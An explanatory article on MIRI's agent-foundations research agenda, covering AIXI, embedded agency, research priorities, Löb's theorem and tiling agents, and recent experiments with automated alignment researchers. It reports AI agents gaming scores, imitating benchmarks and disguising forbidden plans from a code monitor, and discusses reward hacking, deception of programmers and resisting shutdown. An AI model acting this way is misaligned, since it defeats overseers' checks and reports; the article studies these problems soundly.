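# Research agendas on self-referential reasoning and value learning for advanced AI

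## What the agendas set out to do

Between about 2011 and 2018, a small group of researchers drew up technical programmes for AI systems that could reason reliably about themselves and the systems they build, and learn what people value. Most of the group worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the best known of these programmes. It concerned systems more intelligent than their designers. Nobody in 2014 knew how to build such systems, so the work consists mostly of definitions, theorems and small worked models. MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of this research.

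### Agents, utilities and proofs

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A chess program, for example, takes in the position on the board and chooses moves in order to win. The usual way to write down a goal is as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability under that action and adds up the products. This sum is the action's expected utility. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

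Suppose a delivery robot's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives today, 6 to one that arrives tomorrow and 0 to one that never arrives. If the robot takes the short road, the parcel arrives today with probability 0.7 and otherwise never arrives. If it takes the long road, the parcel always arrives tomorrow.

- Short road: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Long road: 1.0 × 6 = 6
- 7 is more than 6, so the robot takes the short road.

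If the utility function leaves out pedestrians on the short road, the robot drives as though they were not there, and a more intelligent robot with the same function would do the same.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list. The axioms that matter most here are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set for the whole numbers. Encoding a program and its steps as numbers turns a claim about what the program does into a claim in arithmetic. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a complicated machine inside a box drops a ball into one of two chutes. Some sentence in the language of PA is true exactly when the ball comes out of the top chute.

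A program can also obtain its own source code through a technique called quining, in which it holds a template of its own text and a rule for filling in the template to produce the complete source. The program can then try to prove things about itself, as it could about any other program. For example, it might search for a proof that it will return the number 5 and choose what to return based on what it finds. Because the search is part of the behaviour that the proof describes, ordinary intuitions about proof are no longer reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, limits what a system that relies on proofs can establish about its own reliability, and it explains much of the difficulty MIRI's researchers encountered.

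### From Friendly AI to a technical agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of AI, and was its only researcher for the first four years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the system has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he thought such a safeguard was bound to fail in the long run. Soares and Fallenstein applied much the same standard thirteen years later when they rejected simple penalties for deception, arguing that a capable agent would look for behaviour that deceives its programmers but falls outside the technical definition of deception.

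In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that designers would have to keep a system's goal fixed while the system modified itself, choose something good for it to do, and find a framework for the goal that did not wipe out humanity as a side effect. He thought the framework was the hard part. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. For the choice of what to do, he proposed that the system act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. For example, a man who asks for box A because he mistakenly believes it holds a diamond would want box B if he knew the diamond was there.

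In 2004, Yudkowsky considered keeping an AI's goal fixed "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". It proved harder than he expected. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on a logical obstacle to doing this, and the obstacle became one of the most studied problems in the programme.

Neither of the early texts contained a problem that a mathematician could work on, and from 2006 the institute put most of its effort into outreach, especially an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The turn to research began with an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers spent a week together and produced a new result on how a probabilistic logic can represent its own truth. The next month Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the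 new name on 30 January and said it also fitted a shift towards more technical work.

In April, MIRI (2013) explained that it would now do only research and would prioritize mathematics over philosophy and strategy. Some problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state precisely. Others could already be stated precisely, and mathematicians could take an interest in them without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as questions about information had through Claude Shannon's work.

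Five workshops followed that year, with 35 participants, mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and people working independently. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates, subjectively by its own account, that the year produced about as much published research on Friendly AI as the previous twelve or thirteen years combined. Those earlier years had produced only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. The review also reports that the senior researchers MIRI hoped to attract commonly complained that the work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

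MIRI reported that AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it, partly because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been raising the subject at conferences. In December 2014, MIRI responded with *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which introduced Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and six supporting papers, one for each major research area. The agenda's original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed it in 2016 to distinguish the document from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel, *Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

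### Three questions and six topics

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their reason for expecting trouble does not depend on malice. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, people are using many of those resources already, and an agent that cares about neither people nor their wishes has a reason to take them. The agenda is an attempt to make progress on three questions:

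- How can designers create an agent that will reliably pursue the goals they give it?
- How can they specify beneficial goals formally?
- How can they ensure that the agent will help its programmers improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes?

A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell shows why reliability is a problem even with simple goals. They set a search algorithm to design an oscillator, and it produced a circuit that used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search could not have found this solution in a simulation that left out radio waves. Specifying goals is a separate problem, because a system could carry out its instructions perfectly and still do harm, as when a machine built to cure cancer kidnaps its test subjects. Correcting a program today means switching it off and editing it. This becomes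 harder once the program can foresee the edit, because an agent will usually satisfy its current preferences better if nobody changes them.

Soares and Fallenstein divide the research into six topics.

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and how to score its success there.
- Decision theory: what "the best available action" means for an agent that will in fact take only one of them.
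- Logical uncertainty: how to hold reasonable beliefs about what follows from things one already knows, for want of time to compute it.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a smarter successor (a system that it builds, or its own modified self) without predicting each of the successor's actions. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.
- Error-tolerant design: how to build an agent that does not resist, or try to cause, its own correction or shutdown, a property that the authors call corrigibility.
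- Value specification: how an agent can learn its operators' preferences from data.

World-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection all belong to the question about reliability, which the authors group under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". Reliability gets more attention because the authors saw the most problems there that researchers could already work on. They did not rank the topics by importance, and they describe solving value learning as vital.

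Researchers had already worked on some of these problems. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better. MIRI lists it as a forerunner of its own work on stable self-improvement. Russell's group at Berkeley approached value learning through machine learning, starting from inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had published with Andrew Ng in 2000. In this method, a system watches someone act and works out what reward that person seems to be maximising.

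### The ideal agent, and the world it leaves out

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory that researchers could use as a picture of perfect reasoning. A predictor sees data one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the data. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with the data, and predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) connects this scheme with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

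Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined it with decision theory to get an agent that also acts, which goes by the name AIXI. At each step $k$ it sends out an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$, and it picks its action by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

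The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that produces a given series of observations and rewards when a universal computer $U$ runs it on a given series of actions. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums average over whatever the environment might send back, and the maxima represent the agent choosing the best action now and at each later step. This is the delivery robot's expected-utility calculation, with reward in place of utility and every computable environment in place of the possible roads.

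Hutter acknowledges that no computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation, though by 2012 researchers had built approximations that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a standard for judging practical designs, so an impractical ideal would still have suited them. They object that AIXI is not part of the world it models. Its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains AIXI. It can learn how the world responds to its actions, but it cannot represent the fact that its own calculations happen in hardware that someone could unplug. An agent that is part of the world would need hypotheses restricted to environments that contain it, but nobody had defined that set or said what it would mean for one such environment to be simpler than another.

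AIXI's reward causes a separate problem. The reward arrives through the agent's input, so an agent that is good at maximising it is likely to seize control of the input instead of changing the world as the designers intended. Designers who want diamonds would have to score the world itself, by counting the diamonds in it, but the agent's model may represent the world in terms that include neither diamonds nor atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of finding the diamonds in such a model ontology identification.

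*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), first published as a series of posts in 2018, rebuilt the agenda around this contrast between an agent outside its world and one inside it. The outside agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. The inside agent is Emmy, a robot in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it, and she is made of the same material as everything else. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her action is just one more fact about the world, and it is not obvious what it means for her to compare it with actions she will not take.

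Demski and Garrabrant draw four problems from Emmy's situation. Decision theory keeps its name from the 2014 agenda. Embedded world-models covers logical uncertainty and the problem of finding a goal's objects in a model that describes the world in other terms. Robust delegation combines Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility, which they view as cases where a less intelligent party has to hand its goals to a more intelligent one. Subsystem alignment has no counterpart among the earlier agenda's six topics. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself whose only aim is to make money, and that part may then propose plans that make money but wreck the world. An agent can also create such a part by accident, because any search through a rich enough space of possible solutions can turn up one that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant warn against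 treating the four problems as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case there is no clear line between the agent's actions and the world's response to them.

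## Choosing which problems to work on first

The six topics in the 2014 agenda are a small part of the work that its authors thought an aligned system would need. Soares and Fallenstein chose them by four criteria:

- Tractable: the topic contains concrete problems on which people can make progress now, before anyone has a working design for a smarter-than-human system.
- Uncrowded: few people are studying it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it along the way.
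- Focused: the results would help people design aligned systems in particular. Work that helps with intelligent systems of every kind could bring powerful AI closer before anyone has the tools to use it safely.
- Unsafe to delegate: people cannot simply leave the topic to AI systems once those systems become good at research.

Error-tolerant design meets all four criteria. In 2014, researchers could already start with toy problems about an agent with a shutdown button. Few people were working on such problems, and the results would mainly matter for safety. Programmers cannot leave the work to an agent that has reasons to deceive them, because its design for preventing deception could itself be deceptive.

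Logical uncertainty is a less clear case. It was tractable, because mathematicians had been studying how to assign probabilities to logical sentences since the 1950s, but it is doubtful whether it meets the focus criterion. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people thought logical uncertainty and decision theory sounded like general AI research, and wanted more emphasis on constraining AI systems or teaching them values. They concede that progress on either topic might make intelligent systems of any kind easier to build, but they expect it to help most with aligned ones. In the agenda's first version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they wrote that it would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, which they changed to "markedly" in the revised version. They offer no way to weigh the benefit to aligned systems against the benefit to AI in general,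 so whether logical uncertainty meets the criterion is a matter of judgement.

They left out program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. They call it crucial for extremely reliable programs and exclude it mainly because an active community was already studying it. Verification was tractable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Verification is less focused on advanced AI, since it helps with any software. It is probably also safer to delegate, because a simple program can check a finished proof no matter who wrote it.

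However, a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct but useless. Designers cannot use verification to decide which statement is worth proving, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted to work on that question.

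### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein do not think testing is enough for a system that may invent strategies its programmers never imagined. They also want designers to understand exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. People can define the problem before the system exists, even though they can't yet explain why that particular system works.

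Computer chess is their example of how much a definition can help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move follows from a position on a chessboard, and the opponent's reply is even less determined. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw every possible continuation of the game as a tree and work backwards from the ends.

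Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

- After A, one reply leads to a win for the player and the other to a loss. The opponent will choose the loss, so A is worth a loss.
- After B, one reply leads to a win and the other to a draw. The opponent will choose the draw, so B is worth a draw.
- A draw is better than a loss, so the player chooses B.

The full game tree for chess is far too large to build, so a practical program looks some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. The tree still matters because it defines the value that the program estimates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar definitions for general intelligence.

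The agenda acknowledges that in many fields application came before theory, and claims only that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The chess analogy gives this claim limited support. Chess already had exact rules and a definition of checkmate when Shannon started, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of acting well in the world. The example is also about how to play well, and has little to do with safety. The agenda's warning that people might build very capable systems from poorly understood methods has held up. Today's language models came from training large networks, without a solved theory of counterfactuals or logical uncertainty.

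MIRI's researchers looked for problems that need theory by imagining a much easier version of the task and asking what they would still be unable to do. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, described a version of this method in a public question session in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). She said that most AI research is about how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, whereas MIRI studied how to achieve it in principle, for example with unlimited computing power.

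One example is the problem of finding diamonds in an agent's world-model. It assumes unlimited computing power and replaces human values with a single goal, making as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined exactly by its atomic structure. The designer still cannot write the program, because a method that finds diamonds in a model made of atoms may fail once the system switches to a model based on quantum physics. The difficulty therefore does not come from a lack of computing power or an inadequate account of human values.

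However, a researcher who assumes unlimited resources will miss the failures that occur only because a real system has limited data or computing time.

In the same session, Soares said he disagreed with Paul Christiano, a researcher who was advising one of MIRI's funders, about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a correct, principled understanding of how it carries out its abstract reasoning. Soares thought this disagreement was one of the main reasons they worked on different projects. It also helps explain why other groups looking at the same risks drew up different lists of problems.

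### Three other lists

A 2015 conference on the future of AI led to the research priorities of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Russell and colleagues wrote them up, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. The list is very broad. It includes the effect of automation on wages, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. For computer scientists it has four areas, each with a short question or complaint attached:

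- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how can designers stop outsiders from manipulating it?
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Verification is therefore on this list, although MIRI had left it out. Under long-term verification, Russell and colleagues also include one of MIRI's problems, how a system that rewrites itself could gain assurance about a successor that reasons in a similar way. The institute's longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, thanks MIRI for its agenda and adds corrigibility, the containment of AI systems, forecasting and policy. Its main omission is an order of priority. The survey predicts that some of the questions will prove less useful than others but does not try to say which.

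MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), starts from the narrower assumption that advanced systems will work somewhat like the learning systems of the time. It lists eight topics. Some are about learning the right goal. For example, a system should notice when its training data do not settle a question, and should pursue goals in the outside world rather than favorable sensor readings. Others are about limiting the damage from a wrong goal, by measuring a system's side effects, having it stop once a result is good enough, or removing its reasons to deceive people and compete for resources. The remaining topics are imitating people at difficult tasks, acting in ways an overseer can assess, and learning concepts that exclude strange borderline cases.

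Taylor and colleagues retell a story to show how training data can leave a question open. An army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did very well. But the network had learned to recognise brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and would ask about one.

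This list leaves out nearly all the work on highly reliable agent design, which MIRI continued separately, but it keeps the earlier agenda's high standards. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Taylor and colleagues reject safeguards that depend on the system's ignorance, and they aim for guarantees that a system will eventually make no significant mistakes. In the question session, someone asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning if it wanted to avoid crowded fields. Taylor answered that these particular topics were neglected. She accepted that others might have studied some of them anyway, perhaps much later, but thought the advantages of starting early outweighed this.

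In the same year, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, Christiano among them, published a list that is much closer to everyday engineering. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe five ways in which an office-cleaning robot could cause an accident:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
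- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues set aside scenarios about superintelligence because they thought these could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They describe MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own and note that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Their list doesn't cover how an agent could trust a smarter successor or what it should believe about unproved mathematics. They also leave out formal verification, but for a different reason than MIRI, since they thought it was often not feasible for modern learning systems.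 They included problems that many researchers had already studied, and point to a sizeable literature on both safe exploration and distributional shift.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the MIRI agenda does not directly address systems that serve several people with different interests, or how to model human thinking. The first criticism seems right, because Soares and Fallenstein mention the question of whose wishes should count but mostly set it aside. The second is less fair, since they do ask how a system could model its operator well enough to work out the operator's preferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases to look for difficulties that the usual frameworks do not adequately cover.

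### Giving the research to AI systems

The delegation criterion can now be tested because AI companies have started giving alignment research to their own models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) asked whether models that already help develop their successors could also help align them. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical for problems whose results a computer can grade, but it also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated.

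A larger set of experiments followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one they chose a small language model and between three and five benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a scoring rule. They kept one further benchmark hidden. Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for a way to train the behaviour out of the small model, for up to 48 hours:

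1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the scores so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it where the other agents can read it.

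The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and training raises it to 0.7, the method has gained 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, so its score is 0.5. To combine three benchmarks, the program multiplies the three shares and takes the cube root. Shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.4. If any share is 0, the combined score is 0, so an agent cannot succeed by ignoring one of the benchmarks. A method also fails if it makes the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

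The best methods closed part of the gap for every behaviour, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and starting the agents from human ideas made no difference. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues also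 say that it is not a direct comparison.

Their last experiment comes closest to the situation that worried MIRI, in which one AI system helps to shape a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent had spent those hours trying to raise the model's score on this same test, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

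Soares and Fallenstein would probably answer with their 2014 argument. In the first version of the agenda, they expected AI systems to do much of the work, but objected to handing over a crucial task before people understand what the task is. For example, they thought people could ask an AI for better approximations to the standard rule for updating probabilities, because probability theory already defines the right answer. Without that theory, it would be much harder to ask for "good ways to update probabilities". In the August experiments, people had already named each behaviour and chosen the tests, but there is no similar test for a theory of counterfactuals.

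They also considered a more indirect plan, in which a system that makes good enough decisions in a limited area works out a better decision theory itself, guided by what people would have wanted. They argued that people did not yet know enough to trust even this plan. The August study shows that some useful safety research can go ahead without a better decision theory, using agents whose reasoning nobody fully understands, though it does not test the indirect plan.

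Chen and colleagues later retitled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which removes "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people can already describe and measure. They acknowledge that agents have no measure to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after days of work. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

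Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, in 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor (some attempts fall into more than one group). None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that are.

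Problems without a clear test are harder to supervise. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why people may miss more errors in automated research than in human research. Training agents to satisfy reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, may use arguments that people cannot evaluate, and may all make the same mistake because they share weights and training data. Human researchers also share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge in the online version of the paper. The worry about shared weights applies to the August study, where Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating.

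Having people check everything may not solve this. Researchers at Arcadia Impact report in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that each of their runs produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and that people who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes automating experimental work first, because its results are easier to check, and using it to improve the methods for evaluating AI research and for detecting agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Better methods would then make it safer to delegate harder questions. But if the first agents already have such goals, they will be helping to build the tests meant to expose them. Soares and Fallenstein gave the same reason in 2014 for not leaving error-tolerant design to AI systems.

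## Proving that a successor can be trusted

An AI system that helps design its own replacement has to judge whether the replacement is good enough. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a strict version of this judgement, in which the agent needs a proof. They looked for agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve further ones, and so on. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced a draft of the paper, compares the result to a repeating pattern of tiles, so this property is called tiling.

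The agent in the paper's model has a goal, G. Except for actions that change nothing important, it takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action achieves G. Building a successor is one possible action. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and G is that the reservoir does not overflow this year. The program could install a faster version of itself with the same goal, axioms and rule. It seems that the program should be able to approve this version easily.

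Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires the parent to decide whether to trust its successor without predicting everything the successor will do. This rules out the most direct check, which is to prove that each of the successor's actions is safe. Soares (2013) explains in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* that if the parent can prove which action the successor will take, the successor is hardly smarter than the parent. Simulating the successor doesn't help either, because if the dam program could run through all the faster version's decisions in advance, for every possible pattern of rainfall, it wouldn't need the faster version.

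The parent can still prove general facts about the successor. For example, it can inspect the design and confirm that the gates move only when the successor has produced a valid proof that moving them achieves G. The difficulty is inferring from this that the successor will achieve G.

### Löb's theorem

For any statement A in the language of arithmetic, □A means that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves A. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if □A, then A", then PA proves A. So if PA can't prove a statement, it also can't prove that a PA proof of that statement would be correct.

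The argument uses three facts about PA:

- Checking: if PA proves A, it also proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce.
- Combining: PA can prove that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, then B is provable too.
- Checking, inside PA: PA can prove that □A implies □□A.

Suppose PA proves "if □A, then A". We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A", using a technique like the one that gives a program access to its own source code. The proof goes as follows.

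1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L is provable as well.
2. L is equivalent to "if □L, then A". Since L and □L are both provable, A is provable. So □L implies □A.
3. By assumption, □A implies A. So □L implies A.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give A.

Let A be the false statement 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Mathematicians still generally believe that everything PA proves is true, but they cannot prove this within PA.

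### The obstacle, line by line

Suppose the dam program and its successor both reason in PA plus some axioms that describe the dam. Löb's theorem still applies to this larger system, and □ now means "provable in the larger system". Let b be any action the successor might take.

1. The parent inspects the design and proves that the successor takes b only if it has a proof that b achieves G.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □(if b, then G).
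3. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that if the successor takes b, then G.
4. To get from line 2 to line 3, the parent needs the statement "if □(if b, then G), then (if b, then G)".
5. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this statement only if it can already prove "if b, then G".
6. The parent does not know which b the successor will choose, and it cannot prove "if b, then G" for every b, because some actions would flood the valley. So it cannot approve the successor.

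This is the Löbian obstacle. The successor may be an exact copy of the parent, and the parent still cannot approve it.

The same difficulty appears even when the second machine never acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may take an action once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows A is provable but cannot conclude that A is true, so it must check the assistant's proof line by line. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can never act.

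Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A deals with the assistant, but Weaver points out that the machine might prove only "A or □A". A ought to be true in either case, yet the machine has proved neither A nor □A, so it still may not act. Ignoring the provability symbol altogether would be worse. PA can prove that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Removing both references to proof gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

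### Running out of stronger systems

A stronger system can establish that a weaker one is reliable. Let PA+1 be PA with extra axioms to the effect that whatever PA proves is true. PA+2 adds the same guarantee for PA+1, and PA+3 adds it for PA+2. An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA+2, and the chain continues like this:

- The PA+3 agent builds a PA+2 agent, because it can prove that PA+2's proofs are correct.
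- The PA+2 agent builds a PA+1 agent.
- The PA+1 agent builds a PA agent.
- The PA agent can still act, but it cannot approve a successor that uses PA or anything stronger.

Starting with a higher-level system only delays the point at which an agent can no longer approve a successor. Soares considers a system called PA+ω, which includes the guarantees of PA+1, PA+2 and so on for every whole number. An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor at any of these levels, but every level is finite, so the chain of successors must still end. If the first successor uses PA+1,000,000, the chain has a million steps left.

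Each generation can also prove less than its parent. Soares's example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. The player eventually wins, whatever the strategy. PA+1 can prove this for hydras of all heights at once, while PA can prove it only for each given height. So a PA+1 agent that hands its work to a PA agent loses some of its mathematical ability.

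### Leaving the work to the next agent

Making every level equally strong avoids the countdown but makes the system inconsistent. Suppose the levels are T0, T1, T2 and so on without end, and each has axioms that guarantee the next level's proofs but not directly its own. T0 can prove that any proof in T0 turns into a proof in T1 if every level number in it goes up by one. Since T0's axioms guarantee T1's proofs, T0 can also prove that its own proofs are correct. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove anything, including 0 = 1.

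The procrastination paradox shows how this kind of trust could affect an agent's behaviour. It involves an endless series of agents, each of which can press a button or leave it to the next agent. The goal is for one of them to press the button eventually, and an agent may leave it only if it can prove that a later agent will press it.

1. The first agent knows that the second will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
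2. If the first agent can trust the second agent's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way.
3. So the first agent leaves the button alone.
4. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so does every later agent. Nobody ever presses the button.

A deadline would prevent this, because the last agent before it could not leave the button to a successor. Löb's theorem also prevents it, since an agent that cannot infer "true" from "provable" cannot complete step 2. The paper *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* finds both dangers in the same formal model, where naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.

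Loosening the safety rule itself can also make it useless. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. This definition implies that if the agent can prove that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that any action is acceptable, whether or not it is safe. The rule therefore permits every action, even though it seems to require a proof of safety at some point.

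### Two constructions that never weaken

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents whose reasoning never falls below a chosen minimum strength, such as that of Peano arithmetic.

One of them repairs the tower of levels by adding a condition. Level n guarantees the proofs of level n+1 only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory much stronger than PA. PA can check this for any particular number by calculation, but it cannot prove that every number passes, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. So T0 can use the guarantee for T1, but it can no longer raise all the level numbers in a proof by one and assume the guarantees still hold.

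The drawback is that an agent using T0 believes ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. T0 can prove that if every number passed the check, the old argument would work again and produce a contradiction. So T0 proves that some number fails, which would mean that ZF is inconsistent. The tower is itself consistent, but Soares notes that no one would want a real agent to hold beliefs like this.

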